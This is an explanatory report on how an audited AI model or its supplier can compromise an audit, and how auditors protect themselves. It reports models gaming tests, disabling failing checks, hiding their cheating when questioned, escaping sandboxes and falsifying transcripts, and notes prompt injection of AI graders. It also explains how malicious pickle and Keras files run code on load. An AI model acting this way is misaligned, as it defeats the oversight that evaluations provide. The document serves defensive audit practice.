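# How an untrusted AI model can compromise its own audit, and how auditors protect themselves

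## The steps of a model audit and what can go wrong at each

An audit of an AI model is a structured examination that gathers evidence about what the model can do, how it behaves, or whether its developer has described it truthfully. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) divides this work into evaluation, which measures properties of a model or of the organisation behind it, and verification, which confirms or refutes a particular claim. The model being audited, called the subject model, is usually a large language model. Auditors often test it as an agent, i.e. with tools that let it run code, read files or open network connections.

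Developers' own teams test models before release. Governments have also set up institutes to test them, including the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the United States and the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in Britain. Independent organisations such as METR and Apollo Research test models too, usually by agreement with the developer, and companies that plan to deploy a model may run their own tests. Some jurisdictions have begun to require audits or related assessments. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, point to rules in New York City, California and the European Union. Some audits are quick, such as UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which they published one week after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released the model.

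The main argument for outside auditors is that developers have a commercial interest in passing their own models. But an outside auditor still works with files and answers that come from the party under examination, or from someone who altered them on the way. The trust boundary separates what the auditor controls (its servers, test questions, scoring code and notes) from what the subject model or its supplier can influence (the files delivered as "the model" and everything the model writes when it runs). Much of an audit consists of moving things across this boundary.

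### What a model artifact contains

A model artifact is everything delivered when someone downloads a model, usually a folder of files or a single file that packs several components together. *The Custody Envelope Threshold* (2026) lists weights, configuration, tokenizer files, custom code, evaluation material, datasets and deployment instructions among the possible contents.

The weights are the numbers the network learned in training. The configuration file describes the network's shape, and loading software needs it first. According to *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026), the Transformers library uses this file to choose the model type and work out its dimensions, and a missing or inconsistent file often stops the model from loading. The tokenizer cuts text into the units the model processes. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack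 Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes how someone who tampers with the tokenizer can change how it splits dangerous strings. The same survey covers adapters, which are add-on weights that can change a model's behaviour without changing the base weights.

The chat template turns a conversation into the exact format that the model learned to recognise. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) explains that in GGUF, a single-file format for open-weight models, the template is a small program that the serving software runs before any user's words reach the model. Users generally assume it only formats text. Some models also come with Python code that runs during loading, and some use pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects, whose files are small programs that run when opened.

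The security policy for PyTorch, a major machine-learning library, states that "running untrusted models is equivalent to running untrusted code". TensorFlow's maintainers, who run another major library, agree and advise users to run untrusted models inside a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that limits the files, tools and networks a program can reach.

### From obtaining the model to reporting on it

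Guidance for evaluators follows the stages of measurement. CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, for instance, goes from setting objectives and choosing tests to running the tests and analyzing the results. For security, dividing the work by what the auditor handles is more useful, and gives seven steps: obtain, check, load, run, inspect internals, score and report.

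The auditor either gets a copy of the model or queries it remotely through an API, an interface to a model running on someone else's servers. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) used both methods. CAISI queried the American comparison models through cloud services, but downloaded GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with public weights, from the sharing platform Hugging Face and ran it on its own cloud servers. Using a copy means bringing the supplier's files into the auditor's systems. With remote access, the auditor receives little more than text, which puts its machines at less risk but lets the supplier control the evidence. Goyal and colleagues simulate a developer abusing this control by answering an auditor's query with the model's response to a different input.

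The auditor should check the model's files before loading them. One check is to compare each file's hash, a short fingerprint of its contents, with the one the supplier published. A match indicates that nobody has altered the file since then, but it doesn't show that the supplier was honest. The auditor can also use a scanner, a program that inspects a model file for dangerous content without loading it. Because the scanner has to read hostile input, an attacker can exploit a flaw in it to get into the auditor's system. If the scanner misses dangerous content, the auditor will also proceed less cautiously than before the scan.

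To load the model, software reads the configuration, builds the empty network and fills in the weights. Depending on the format, this can involve deserialization (rebuilding objects in memory from a saved file) and the supplier's own code. Both can run untrusted code with all the permissions of the auditor's account before the auditor has asked the model any questions.

The auditor runs the model by giving it questions or tasks. A question-and-answer test returns only text, but in an agentic test the model issues commands that a computer under the auditor's control carries out, normally in a sandbox. UK AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* describes how the institute's open-source testing software, Inspect, stays outside the sandbox and sends in the commands that the model requests, while the model itself runs elsewhere. Those commands cross the trust boundary, and so does any traffic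 that leaves the sandbox for the internet or for a service shared with other machines. Auditors base most of their later judgements on the transcript, which records what the model reasoned, did and received during the run.

Some auditors also inspect the model's internals. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes black-box access (queries and outputs), grey-box access to some internals, and white-box access to everything, including the ability to retrain the model. It argues that auditors who can see activations, the numbers a network computes while processing an input, can test a model more robustly than with queries alone. The activations come from the model under audit, and the tools that collect them may need the supplier's code. An auditor who carefully isolated the model for earlier tests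 may now open it in research software on a workstation also used for other work.

A scorer, which can be a program or another model, then decides whether each run passed. In coding tasks, it often executes the subject model's code against tests. For open-ended answers, auditors commonly use an AI grader, a language model that reads the answer or the transcript and marks it. In both cases, the subject model wrote the scorer's input. Text in an answer can even act as an instruction to the grader, which is called prompt injection.

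The final step is the report, which the supplier may again influence. Goyal and colleagues describe the only outside investigation of an OpenAI security incident in July 2026. The three researchers who carried it out had six days and seven agreed questions, could not query the main model involved, and had to let OpenAI redact non-public information. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) states that, except where noted, the redactions removed nothing important to the investigators' conclusions, but readers cannot check this.

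### Three kinds of damage

The most familiar danger is a takeover of the auditor's systems, because any malicious file poses the same risk. Auditors are attractive targets because their networks may hold other developers' unreleased models, access keys, and private test questions that lose their value once they leak.

A result can be falsified without damaging any machine. The score then no longer reflects the subject model, and it can be wrong in either direction. Charnock and colleagues describe false negatives, where evaluators miss a dangerous capability, and false positives, where they overestimate one. Even a detail as small as a prompt can distort a score. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 did 5–10% worse on mathematics tests without a particular prompt from its developer, Z.ai.

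An audit can harm people who had no part in it. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) both describe agents under test that acted against real organisations.

Code that runs while a model loads could by itself take over the machine, rewrite the scores and use the machine's network connection to attack someone else.

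| Step | What crosses the trust boundary | What can go wrong | Kind of damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obtain | The supplier's files, or its answers to remote queries | Someone has tampered with the files; the supplier substitutes other answers | Falsified result; takeover at a later step |
| Check | File contents that the scanner reads | The scanner misses dangerous content, or the file exploits a flaw in the scanner | Takeover |
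| Load | Configuration, saved objects, custom code | The supplier's instructions run on the auditor's machine | Takeover; falsified result; harm to third parties |
| Run | The model's commands and network traffic | The model leaves the sandbox or finds the answers; wrong settings degrade it | Takeover; falsified result; harm to third parties |
| Inspect internals | Activations, and any model code the tools need | Code runs in poorly isolated research software; measurements mislead | Takeover; falsified result |
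| Score | Answers, submitted code, transcripts | The model alters the scorer; the grader obeys text in an answer | Falsified result; takeover if submitted code runs unprotected |
| Report | The supplier's claims, terms and redactions | The report omits or overstates a finding | Falsified result; harm to those who rely on it |

### Where the damage comes from

A malicious supplier can plant code or hidden behaviour in an artifact, and so can an intruder who tampers with an honest supplier's files after publication. When the PyTorch Foundation took on safetensors, a safer format than pickle, it acknowledged that pickle had made it possible for bad actors to run code from inside shared model files. In such cases somebody intends to do harm, or at least to pass the audit dishonestly, and the auditor can look for traces of that in the files.

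A capable model can do comparable damage even when the supplier is honest, the files are clean, and the model is only trying to finish its task. This can happen when the scorer doesn't measure what the auditor meant to test. In late 2025, CAISI published the results of a search of its own test logs for such cases. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs for models to fix, CAISI found that OpenAI's o4-mini had passed five of 498 tasks without a genuine fix, including one where it disabled the check that kept failing. In a cybersecurity test, several models were supposed to affect a server through one specified flaw but did so by other means. The scorer still passed them because it checked only the state of the server.

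CAISI found that successful cheating was relatively rare on most of its benchmarks and that attempts were much more common, but the models in those logs are now old. In July 2026, UK AISI reported that every model it had tested for cheating had attempted it, though not necessarily in every run. The institute defines cheating as taking a shortcut to the goal through an action that is outside the task's scope or against its rules. It is more worrying for an auditor that the models did not reliably report the cheating when testers asked and often did not mention it in their written reasoning.

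Greater capability does not remove the problem. Engineers at Anthropic observe that stronger models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding unexpected paths to a goal, and they have seen Claude models "helpfully" escape a sandbox to complete a task. In the OpenAI incident, agents given impossible tasks tried to trick the scorer, and METR found small falsified passages in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. Vetting the supplier and scanning the files would not have stopped any of this. The lack of hostile intent does not excuse the model's conduct either. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) names recklessness in pursuit of a narrow goal as one of two main alignment failures behind the incidents in tests of the company's own models.

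Auditors can also distort results by misconfiguring the audit. CAISI once left a solution in a task's configuration file, where agents found it. Using the wrong chat template, or saving memory by rounding the weights too coarsely, can degrade a model that the auditor hosts, and the aggregate scores may not show it. *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from the government institutes in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, therefore advises evaluators to compare early results with published ones. CAISI did this for GLM-5.2 by reproducing Z.ai's own scores on two benchmarks.

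Network mistakes can do more harm to outsiders. In the incidents that Anthropic disclosed, a misconfiguration left internet access open even though the prompt stated that the model had none. The company later admitted that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. Such a misconfiguration may do no harm for months, until an auditor tests a model capable enough to use it.

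### Why a falsified pass can be worse than no audit

A hypothetical ministry wants a model to draft decisions on benefit claims, and one in ten of the models on offer has a hidden flaw serious enough to hurt claimants. Without an audit, the ministry knows that it faces a 10% risk, so its officials check every draft. It then hires an auditor whose tests, when they work, catch 90% of flawed models and wrongly fail 5% of sound ones. Of 1,000 models, 10 flawed and 855 sound ones would pass. The chance that a model that passes is flawed is then 10 in 865, or about 1.2%, and the ministry reasonably drops the checks.

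Suppose instead that each flawed model comes with a file that runs code during loading and rewrites the score. All 100 flawed models then pass along with the 855 sound ones, so 10.5% of the models that pass are flawed, about nine times what the ministry believes. The ministry has given up its checks because of an audit from which it learned nothing.

A falsified pass harms a ministry mainly by leading it to skip checks it would otherwise have made. Audits exist so that people can rely on them. Brundage and colleagues expect companies and government agencies to use shared independent assessments in place of their own, and insurers to draw on them when they write cover, so a single falsified pass could mislead many buyers at once. A takeover that the auditor notices is easier to contain, because the auditor can withdraw the result and start again.

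The same authors propose four levels of assurance for audits. Auditors can rule out materially significant deception by the audited company only at the highest level. In January 2026, they judged the top two levels not yet feasible and placed the best current practice at the lowest.

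## Choosing between remote access, a copy of the weights and work on the developer's premises

The auditor first has to decide where the subject model will run. The auditor can query it remotely, run a copy of the weights, or work at the developer's offices or inside its computer systems. This choice largely determines whose machines handle the model's files and who produces the evidence.

The auditor can choose freely if the weights are public. The developer decides if the model is closed, meaning that the weights are kept secret. *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, describes the institute's work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* relays a Financial Times report that Anthropic declined to give the institute access to the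 model before its release in September 2026, although similar American organisations had it. More developers will soon negotiate such terms. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that six American companies have agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December.

### Remote access

Brundage and colleagues report that most outside evaluators get black-box access. With this access, no model files reach the auditor's machines, so no code in those files can run there during loading, but the auditor still has to treat the model's answers and commands as untrusted.

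The auditor also cannot confirm which model is answering. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes how a dishonest provider could recognise benchmark questions and treat them differently, or mix answers from the advertised model with a substitute's. Statistical tests can catch some of this. *API-TAIL* (2026) scores each answer by how typical it is of the claimed model. Honest providers differ in settings such as temperature, which controls how random the answers are, so the method looks for answers that are atypical at every temperature. On 26 honest services, the false-alarm rate was at most 6.9%. When a tenth of the answers came from a substitute, the method detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 experimental settings. One check takes 200 requests and costs less than $0.16 in API charges.

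The auditor needs a copy of the claimed model to do the scoring, and the trials used two open-weight models. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) also covers only providers that serve open-weight models. For a closed model, an auditor could compare the answers it received during the audit with those of the released product, but an ordinary update between the audit and the release would look much like a substitution.

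Remote testing also shows the test questions to the supplier. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) points out that an API delivers them in plain text, so they could enter later training data even by accident. A contract that forbids logging helps only if the supplier keeps to it.

### A copy of the weights

With a copy of the weights, the auditor can read activations, retrain the model, repeat a run under identical conditions and keep the test questions private. The supplier also can't switch models partway through the audit. But the auditor has to load the supplier's files, which could contain hostile code or configuration.

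A copy of the weights doesn't prove that customers get the same model, because the developer could give the auditor a better-behaved model than the one it sells. This is less of a concern when the weights are public, because the auditor can download the same file as users who run the model themselves.

Outside auditors rarely get copies of closed frontier models. Trask and colleagues write that evaluators with direct access to the weights tend to have close ties to the developer, for example as employees. They know of no outside evaluator who has received unencrypted frontier weights to protect a benchmark. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues found that outsiders had not yet piloted white-box access on closed models.

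### Work inside the developer's systems

An auditor working on the developer's premises can study a model in depth without the weights leaving the site. Brundage and colleagues describe two arrangements that could support this. Clean rooms are isolated environments for analysing sensitive information, and clean teams are groups whose members see confidential material but take no part in competitive decisions. The developer's machines load the files, so a malicious artifact would affect them first. The auditor is still at some risk because it may take home result files or a laptop that it connected to the developer's network. For example, a pickle file of saved activations could run code when the auditor opens it.

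The main drawback of working on the developer's premises is that the auditor depends on the developer to provide the tools, keep the logs and control which version of the model runs under a given name. The developer may also withhold the most important model, as happened to the METR and Redwood investigators of OpenAI's July 2026 incident. An auditor can bring its own test code and ask for a hash of the weights in use, but the developer's computer calculates that hash. The developer can usually watch the tests too, so the auditor's questions are no more private than with remote access.

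### Access levels and the EU Code of Practice

Where the model runs doesn't determine how much the auditor can see. A developer can offer activations through an API, or invite auditors to its offices and let them do no more than type questions. Charnock and colleagues classify access by its depth instead. They separate access to the model, information about it and time for the evaluation, and combine these into three levels:

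| Level | Access to the model | Information from the developer | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries, outputs and written reasoning; versions from different points in training or without safety training; safety filters on or off | Outline of the training data, system prompt, statements about internal test results, safeguards and their performance | Minor updates; models that pose low risk |
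| AL2 | AL1, plus retraining on the auditor's data, control over sampling, the probability of each output token, and the filters' responses | AL1, plus tool and sampling settings and detailed internal test methods | Significant jumps in capability |
| AL3 | AL2, plus full access to activations, gradients (how the output changes with each weight) and filters; retraining towards a goal the auditor sets | AL2, plus a breakdown of the datasets, full internal test reports and staff access rules | Release decisions that depend on the result |

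Auditors get at least 20 business days at AL1 and AL2, and more at AL3. In practice, the outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week.

Charnock and colleagues argue that deeper access makes an evaluation more rigorous but increases the developer's security risk. Token probabilities, for instance, let evaluators estimate performance directly instead of drawing many samples, but could help them work out the model's architecture. Retraining the model can bring out harmful abilities that ordinary questions miss, but the data and bypass methods used could help attackers if leaked. More information does not make up for shallow access. Even an evaluator who has the full training dataset may find it very hard to detect through queries a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers.

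They think developers can probably manage these risks with technical, legal and physical safeguards, and that AL2 is already feasible. The case for AL2 is fairly strong, since companies have offered most of its parts before, including token probabilities and retraining on custom data. AL3 has less support, because the evidence that white-box methods work comes from models with public weights.

The levels are the authors' own reading of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can follow to show that they meet the EU AI Act. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) says that following the Code is optional. It also says that the European Commission's enforcement was due to begin on 2 August 2026 and can include demanding access to a model. According to the Commission, the safety and security chapter concerns only the few providers of the most advanced models.

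Signatories to the Code agree to have qualified independent evaluators test such a model, unless it is similarly safe to one already assessed or they search early and find nobody qualified. They must give evaluators adequate access, information, time and computing power. Access includes, "as appropriate", activations, gradients, raw output scores, written reasoning and the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. Signatories must not undermine an external evaluation by storing or analysing its inputs and outputs without the evaluators' express permission.

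The Code defines "appropriate" through three standards: best practice, the state of the art, and more innovative methods that go beyond it. Charnock and colleagues match these to AL1, AL2 and AL3, but the match is open to dispute. The Code mentions activations and gradients as part of adequate access, while their scheme reserves full access to both for the most experimental level. They also treat 20 business days as a minimum, but the Code gives that period as an example of what is appropriate in most cases. A developer and an auditor could therefore both cite the Code for quite different terms.

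### The developer's fear of theft

Developers, in turn, worry that an auditor will leak or steal the model. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) consulted 39 experts for *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a Google-supported report for the British defence institute RUSI. It sets out seven categories of risk: model theft, reconstruction of a model's capabilities, tampering with the model, bypassing its safeguards, accidental exposure, stolen credentials and access that stays open after the work ends.

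Hurel and colleagues' clearest example of accidental exposure is Meta's LLaMA. In February 2023, Meta distributed the model to approved outside researchers, and the full weights then appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. But keeping the weights on the developer's own servers doesn't remove the risk, because someone can still train an imitation on the model's answers, a technique called distillation. OpenAI has said that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have done this to its models through the API. Hurel and colleagues therefore describe the risk as a gradient, rather than treating black-box access as safe and white-box access as dangerous.

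The Code gives developers further reasons to refuse auditors a copy of the weights. Signatories commit to registering every device that stores unreleased weights, preventing copying to devices they do not manage, and running background checks on employees and contractors who might gain access. These measures would have to cover an auditor's server. Developers can also require auditors to sign confidentiality agreements and use temporary accounts with few permissions.

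The two frameworks use the same labels differently. Hurel and colleagues place raw written reasoning and system prompts at AL2, while Charnock and colleagues include both in AL1. An agreement that promises "AL2" should therefore list each item the auditor will receive. Neither framework helps much with the auditor's own security, because Charnock and colleagues discuss risks to developers, and Hurel and colleagues focus on human attackers and accidents and say little about misbehaviour by the model.

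### Hosted access and secure hardware

Keeping the weights off the auditor's machines protects the developer against theft and the auditor against hostile files. One compromise is a hosted service, where the developer runs deeper tests through an API and returns the measurements. OpenAI and Anthropic have partly done this by giving UK AISI and CAISI several versions of their safety filters, along with the filters' scores and design details. With a hosted service, the auditor still has to trust that the measurements came from the right model.

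Secure hardware is meant to reduce that trust. An enclave, also called a trusted execution environment, is a protected part of a processor that encrypts what it holds in memory and isolates it from the rest of the machine. According to Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), it could protect weights even from attackers who have broken into the servers. The enclave also produces an attestation, a signed report containing hashes of the software it has loaded. The chip's manufacturer certifies the signing key, so each side can check what will run before sending anything.

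*Attestable Audits* (2025) describes such a design. The developer uploads an encrypted model and the auditor uploads encrypted tests to the enclave, which releases only an overall result. The enclave can also compress the model and certify which original the compressed version came from, so others can link an audit of that version to the full model the developer deploys.

In the first trial, in 2024, the non-profit OpenMined, UK AISI and Anthropic used stand-ins for the secrets, testing GPT-2, an old public model, on five rows of a biology dataset. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that the process took 28 minutes on a joint call, including only 71 seconds to move the files and run the test. People spent nearly all the remaining time agreeing on what to run.

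In 2026, Google tried the method with its proprietary model Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The evaluation institute AVERI tested the model with unreleased prompts from the benchmark organisation MLCommons, and Singapore's AI safety institute used its own private set. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) states that the evaluators could not see the weights and Google could not see the prompts.

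The technical report, written by Google staff and people from all four partner organisations, acknowledges several gaps. Each side was supposed to inspect the other's code, or at least confirm that any hidden parts called only approved functions that could not send data out. Google's software contained proprietary components that did not fit this scheme, but AVERI accepted the arrangement. Google's services also signed and verified the attestation. An enclave normally protects its users unless the cloud operator and the chip manufacturer collude, but here the cloud operator belonged to the company under audit.

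The pilot ran on a single graphics processor, whereas the largest models need many. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) warns that trusted output from one chip may give auditors too little information about a model spread over many. Both trials tested ordinary questions and answers, so they don't establish that outsiders can inspect activations in this way.

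Trask and colleagues also speculate that an enclave would shut down if a model altered the software used to test it, because the hash would no longer match. That would require repeated checks while the model runs, but they describe hashing each layer of software as it loads. They also warn that someone with access could change the code after the enclave has signed the hash.

### Matching the option to the question

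An auditor checking whether a public product answers dangerous questions has little reason to seek access to the weights. An auditor looking for a hidden backdoor has more reason to seek a copy, or hosted access to the model's internals if the developer refuses. If the main concern is that the supplier will train on the test questions, a copy protects them best, and an enclave is the most promising alternative for a closed model.

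| Option | Questions it can answer | Attacks that become possible | Whom the auditor must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote queries | How the model behind the API behaves | The supplier substitutes a model or learns the questions; outputs attack the grader or the auditor's tools | The supplier, for the model's identity and the secrecy of the questions |
| Hosted access to internals | Also how likely each output is and, if offered, what happens inside the model | The same, plus false measurements | The supplier, for the measurements as well |
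| Copy of the weights | Behaviour and internals of the delivered files, with repeatable tests | Files run hostile code on the auditor's machines; thieves target the auditor for the weights | The supplier, for the match with the deployed model; the auditor's own isolation |
| Developer's premises | Anything the developer's tools and records allow | The developer hides data, changes the model or watches the tests; files taken home carry hostile code | The developer, for tools, logs and the choice of model |
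| Secure enclave | So far, answers to private questions | Hidden code leaks the questions; flaws in the hardware or software; outputs attack the grader | The chip manufacturers, whoever verifies the attestation, and the author of any code the auditor cannot inspect |

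## How opening a model file can run code

A running model exists in memory as a set of linked objects, such as arrays of weights, layers and settings. To share the model, its developer saves these objects to a file as a sequence of bytes. Loading the file on the auditor's machine rebuilds the objects, a process called deserialization. The loading software only has to copy data into place if the file contains just numbers, but to rebuild whole objects it must also find the code that defines each type and often call a function. In some formats the file specifies which functions to call, so a malicious supplier can choose harmful ones.

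### The pickle machine

Pickle is the main format of this type. A comment in Python's source code defines a pickle as "a program for a virtual pickle machine". The machine is a small interpreter built into Python that runs the file's instructions in order, once each, until it reaches a stop instruction. It keeps the values it is working on in a stack, where it adds and removes items at the top, and stores values it will need again in a memo. Most instructions put a value on the stack or combine several values into a list or similar structure. When the machine stops, it returns the object on top of the stack, which may be a whole model or just a collection of weights.

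The machine that reads a pickle file has no loops, conditions or arithmetic, so the file can't compute much by itself. The danger comes from instructions that let it use the rest of Python. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts these into import, invoke and alter. To import, the machine usually reads the name of a module and of a function or class inside it, loads the module and puts the function or class on the stack. To invoke, it takes a function and its inputs from the stack, calls the function and puts the result back. To alter, it changes an existing object, for instance by adding an entry to a list.

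Even a harmless model file needs to import functions, call them and alter objects when it is loaded. To restore an array of weights, Python might import a library function that builds arrays, put the array's dimensions and numbers on the stack, call the function, and attach the result to a layer. *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) explains that a class can specify which function Python should call, and with what inputs, to restore its objects. An attacker can use the same mechanism to call a function that runs operating-system commands. Loading a file can also alter objects outside the model, so one step can change what a later step does.

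A malicious file can run a harmful function without containing that function's code. According to the Python documentation's *pickle* page, pickle saves functions and classes only by name, and the computer opening the file must already have the module that defines them. This requirement gives little protection, because every Python installation includes functions that delete files or start other programs. A malicious file can also rebuild a working model after running its attack, so the fact that a model loads and works is no evidence that its file is safe.

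Pickle restores objects by calling functions, so no software update can remove this danger without changing what pickle does. Pickle's documentation tells users to open only data they trust. It contrasts pickle with JSON, a text format for simple structured data, where opening an untrusted file does not in itself let an attacker run code.

A file's name doesn't reliably show whether it contains pickle. PyTorch and other libraries often pack pickle data inside an archive, and the loading software passes that data to the pickle machine. Files of numerical arrays, such as saved activations, can also contain pickle.

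Kellas and colleagues report that researchers have found pickle models on Hugging Face that steal credentials or give an attacker remote control of the machine, and that almost all malicious models there use pickle. An earlier study found 91 malicious models in three months of monitoring the site.

### How many models still use pickle

Qin and colleagues examined 10,023 Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, each with more than 1,000 downloads a month. They found 9,544 pickle-based files in 929 (9.3%) of the repositories. Publishers of these 929 included OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM, and the most popular model among them had 7.2 million downloads a month.

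To get this count, they selected 10,125 files whose extensions suggested pickle. They accepted 8,859 as pickle because Hugging Face had valid pickle-scan results for them. They tested the rest, for example by loading PyTorch files in an isolated container, and confirmed that 685 more were pickle. Another 580 did not need pickle, and they could not access the last file.

Kellas and colleagues had reported a much higher figure, 44.9% of popular repositories, for March 2025. They used a similar download threshold but included repositories of any age, many of which date from before safetensors was common. They also identified file formats by extension, without checking the contents. The 44.9% includes repositories that offered both safetensors and pickle files, and only 21% had pickle alone.

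The age of the repositories probably explains most of the gap between 44.9% and 9.3%, so the two figures don't show that pickle use fell that much in about a year. Checking the files' contents probably explains little of the gap, since it removed only about 6% of the suspected files in the newer study. Old models also remain in heavy use. In March 2025, 29 of the 100 most downloaded models came only as pickle. An auditor of a new language model will usually receive safetensors, but may still meet pickle when comparing it with an older model or testing a vision system.

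### Two ways to classify formats

The fullest comparison of the alternatives comes from Politecnico di Milano. Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025), in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, examined the formats that five widely used machine-learning libraries recommend: PyTorch, TensorFlow, Keras, scikit-learn and XGBoost. They classify each format on two axes:

- A code-based format saves program objects directly, as pickle does. A data-based format describes the model in a notation such as JSON.
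- A self-contained format has everything needed to restore the model. Other formats store only part of it, usually the weights, and the user must get the code for the model's architecture elsewhere.

Digregorio and colleagues left safetensors and GGUF for future work. Qin and colleagues class both as data-based, and Kellas and colleagues describe safetensors as storing only weights. GGUF is harder to place on the second axis because a GGUF file contains the weights, a description of the model and often a chat template, but the serving software supplies the code for the architecture.

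| Software and format | Code-based or data-based | Contents | What can run |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch, full loading | Code-based (pickle) | Self-contained, unless the model uses a custom class | Any code, by design |
| PyTorch, weights-only loading | Code-based (pickle) | Weights only | Only operations on a short list |
| Keras, `.keras` file with safe mode on | Data-based (JSON) | Self-contained | Layers from Keras and other approved code, if the checks work |
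| Keras, `.keras` file with safe mode off | Mixed | Self-contained | Any code, by design |
| Keras, older HDF5 file | Mixed | Self-contained | Any code, unless a recent version applies safe mode |
| TensorFlow SavedModel | Data-based | Self-contained | A TensorFlow program, which can reach files and the network |
| scikit-learn, pickle and its variants | Code-based | Self-contained | Any code, by design |
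| scikit-learn, Skops file | Data-based (JSON) | Self-contained | Types on an approved list, or that the user approves |
| ONNX | Data-based | Self-contained | A limited set of mathematical operations, which external libraries can extend |
| safetensors | Data-based | Weights only | Nothing from the file |
| GGUF | Data-based | Weights, description and often a chat template | The chat template, when the model is in use |

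The PyTorch rows show that the danger of a format can depend on how the auditor opens the file. With weights-only loading, PyTorch still reads a pickle but uses a restricted loader, which refuses any operation that isn't on its allowlist.

*Deep Dive into the Abuse of DL APIs* (2026) describes TensorFlow's SavedModel format as inherently safer than pickle because it does not directly run arbitrary Python code, but Digregorio and colleagues list it as able to run arbitrary code by design. A SavedModel file stores a complete TensorFlow program, and earlier research showed that such a program could use TensorFlow's legitimate functions to read files and send network messages. This happens when the model processes an input, so an auditor who isolates the machine for loading and then relaxes the restrictions for testing would still be exposed.

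ONNX, a format for moving models between libraries, stores a model as a graph of predefined operations and drops the original Python objects. Scikit-learn's documentation calls it the most secure option, but recommends it only for running models, so it may not suit an auditor who wants to retrain one. Kellas and colleagues note that ONNX and SavedModel permit operations that attackers could abuse in some settings, although nobody had observed such an attack outside research.

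XGBoost, a library for decision-tree models, can save a model as a JSON file that contains no code, because the structure of these models is fixed. But its documentation recommends pickle when users also need to preserve the training settings.

Digregorio and colleagues also compared five sharing platforms: Hugging Face, Kaggle Models, TensorFlow Hub, Keras Hub and PyTorch Hub. Only Hugging Face documented its own scans for malicious files. Kaggle relied partly on the isolation of its online workspaces, which doesn't protect an auditor who downloads the model. PyTorch Hub fetches a repository from GitHub and runs its loading code without any automatic check, so it can run hostile code regardless of the weights' format.

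### Flaws in features advertised as secure

The most important part of the Politecnico study is a search for flaws in two formats whose makers promised to restore a complete model safely. One is the `.keras` format with safe mode, which is meant to block Python code embedded in a model's layers. The other is Skops, a Hugging Face library that saves scikit-learn models and asks users to approve any unfamiliar types before loading. Both use JSON instead of pickle.

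Public records listed no earlier flaws in safe mode or the `.keras` format, and only one in Skops. By studying the source code by hand, Digregorio and colleagues found six zero-days, each of which let a malicious file run any code the attacker chose. They reported them to the maintainers, who have fixed all six:

| Software | Flaw | Fixed in version |
|---|---|---|
| Keras | A file could name an ordinary Python function where Keras expected a layer | 3.9 |
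| Keras | A file could use Keras's own functions to switch off safe mode during loading | 3.11.0 |
| Keras | Safe mode had no effect on older HDF5 files, and Keras gave no warning | 3.11.3 |
| Skops | The check did not cover every part of an object that the loader went on to use | 0.12.0 |
| Skops | A misleading module name could hide which function the loader would call | 0.12.0 |
| Skops | A tool for writing model documentation silently opened some files with an unprotected pickle loader | 0.13.0 |

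The second Keras flaw shows how hard such repairs are. To fix the first flaw, the developers restricted imports to a short list of modules, mostly Keras's own, but those modules included functions that could turn off the protection. Corgea's *Keras is vulnerable to Deserialization of Untrusted Data* lists all versions before 3.11.0 as affected.

Google's security team, which handles reports about Keras, at first declined to fix the third flaw, telling the researchers that it "won't treat Keras safe_mode as a security boundary". The Keras developers disagreed and extended safe mode to the older files. *GHSA-36rr-ww3j-vrjv* (2025), an entry in OSV, a public database of software flaws, describes the original behaviour as silently ignoring the user's setting.

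More flaws in Keras have come to light since then:

- INCIBE's *CVE-2025-49655* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes another way around safe mode in versions 3.11.0 to 3.11.2.
- OSV's *CVE-2026-1462* (2026) describes how a Keras file could bring in a TensorFlow SavedModel despite safe mode in version 3.13.0, and run code once the model was in use. The entry lists a fix.
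- OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3631* (2026) concerns functions for copying models and rebuilding layers. If nobody had set safe mode either way, they treated it as switched off. Versions 3.12.3 and 3.15.0 fix this.
- INCIBE's *CVE-2026-12484* (2026) reports a similar problem in version 3.15.0, where a function for rebuilding one type of layer opens pickle data unless the surrounding program has turned on safe mode.

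The last two affect auditors who inspect a model's internals more than people who only load it. These auditors should turn on safe mode explicitly and check whether a newer release has fixed the flaw in 3.15.0.

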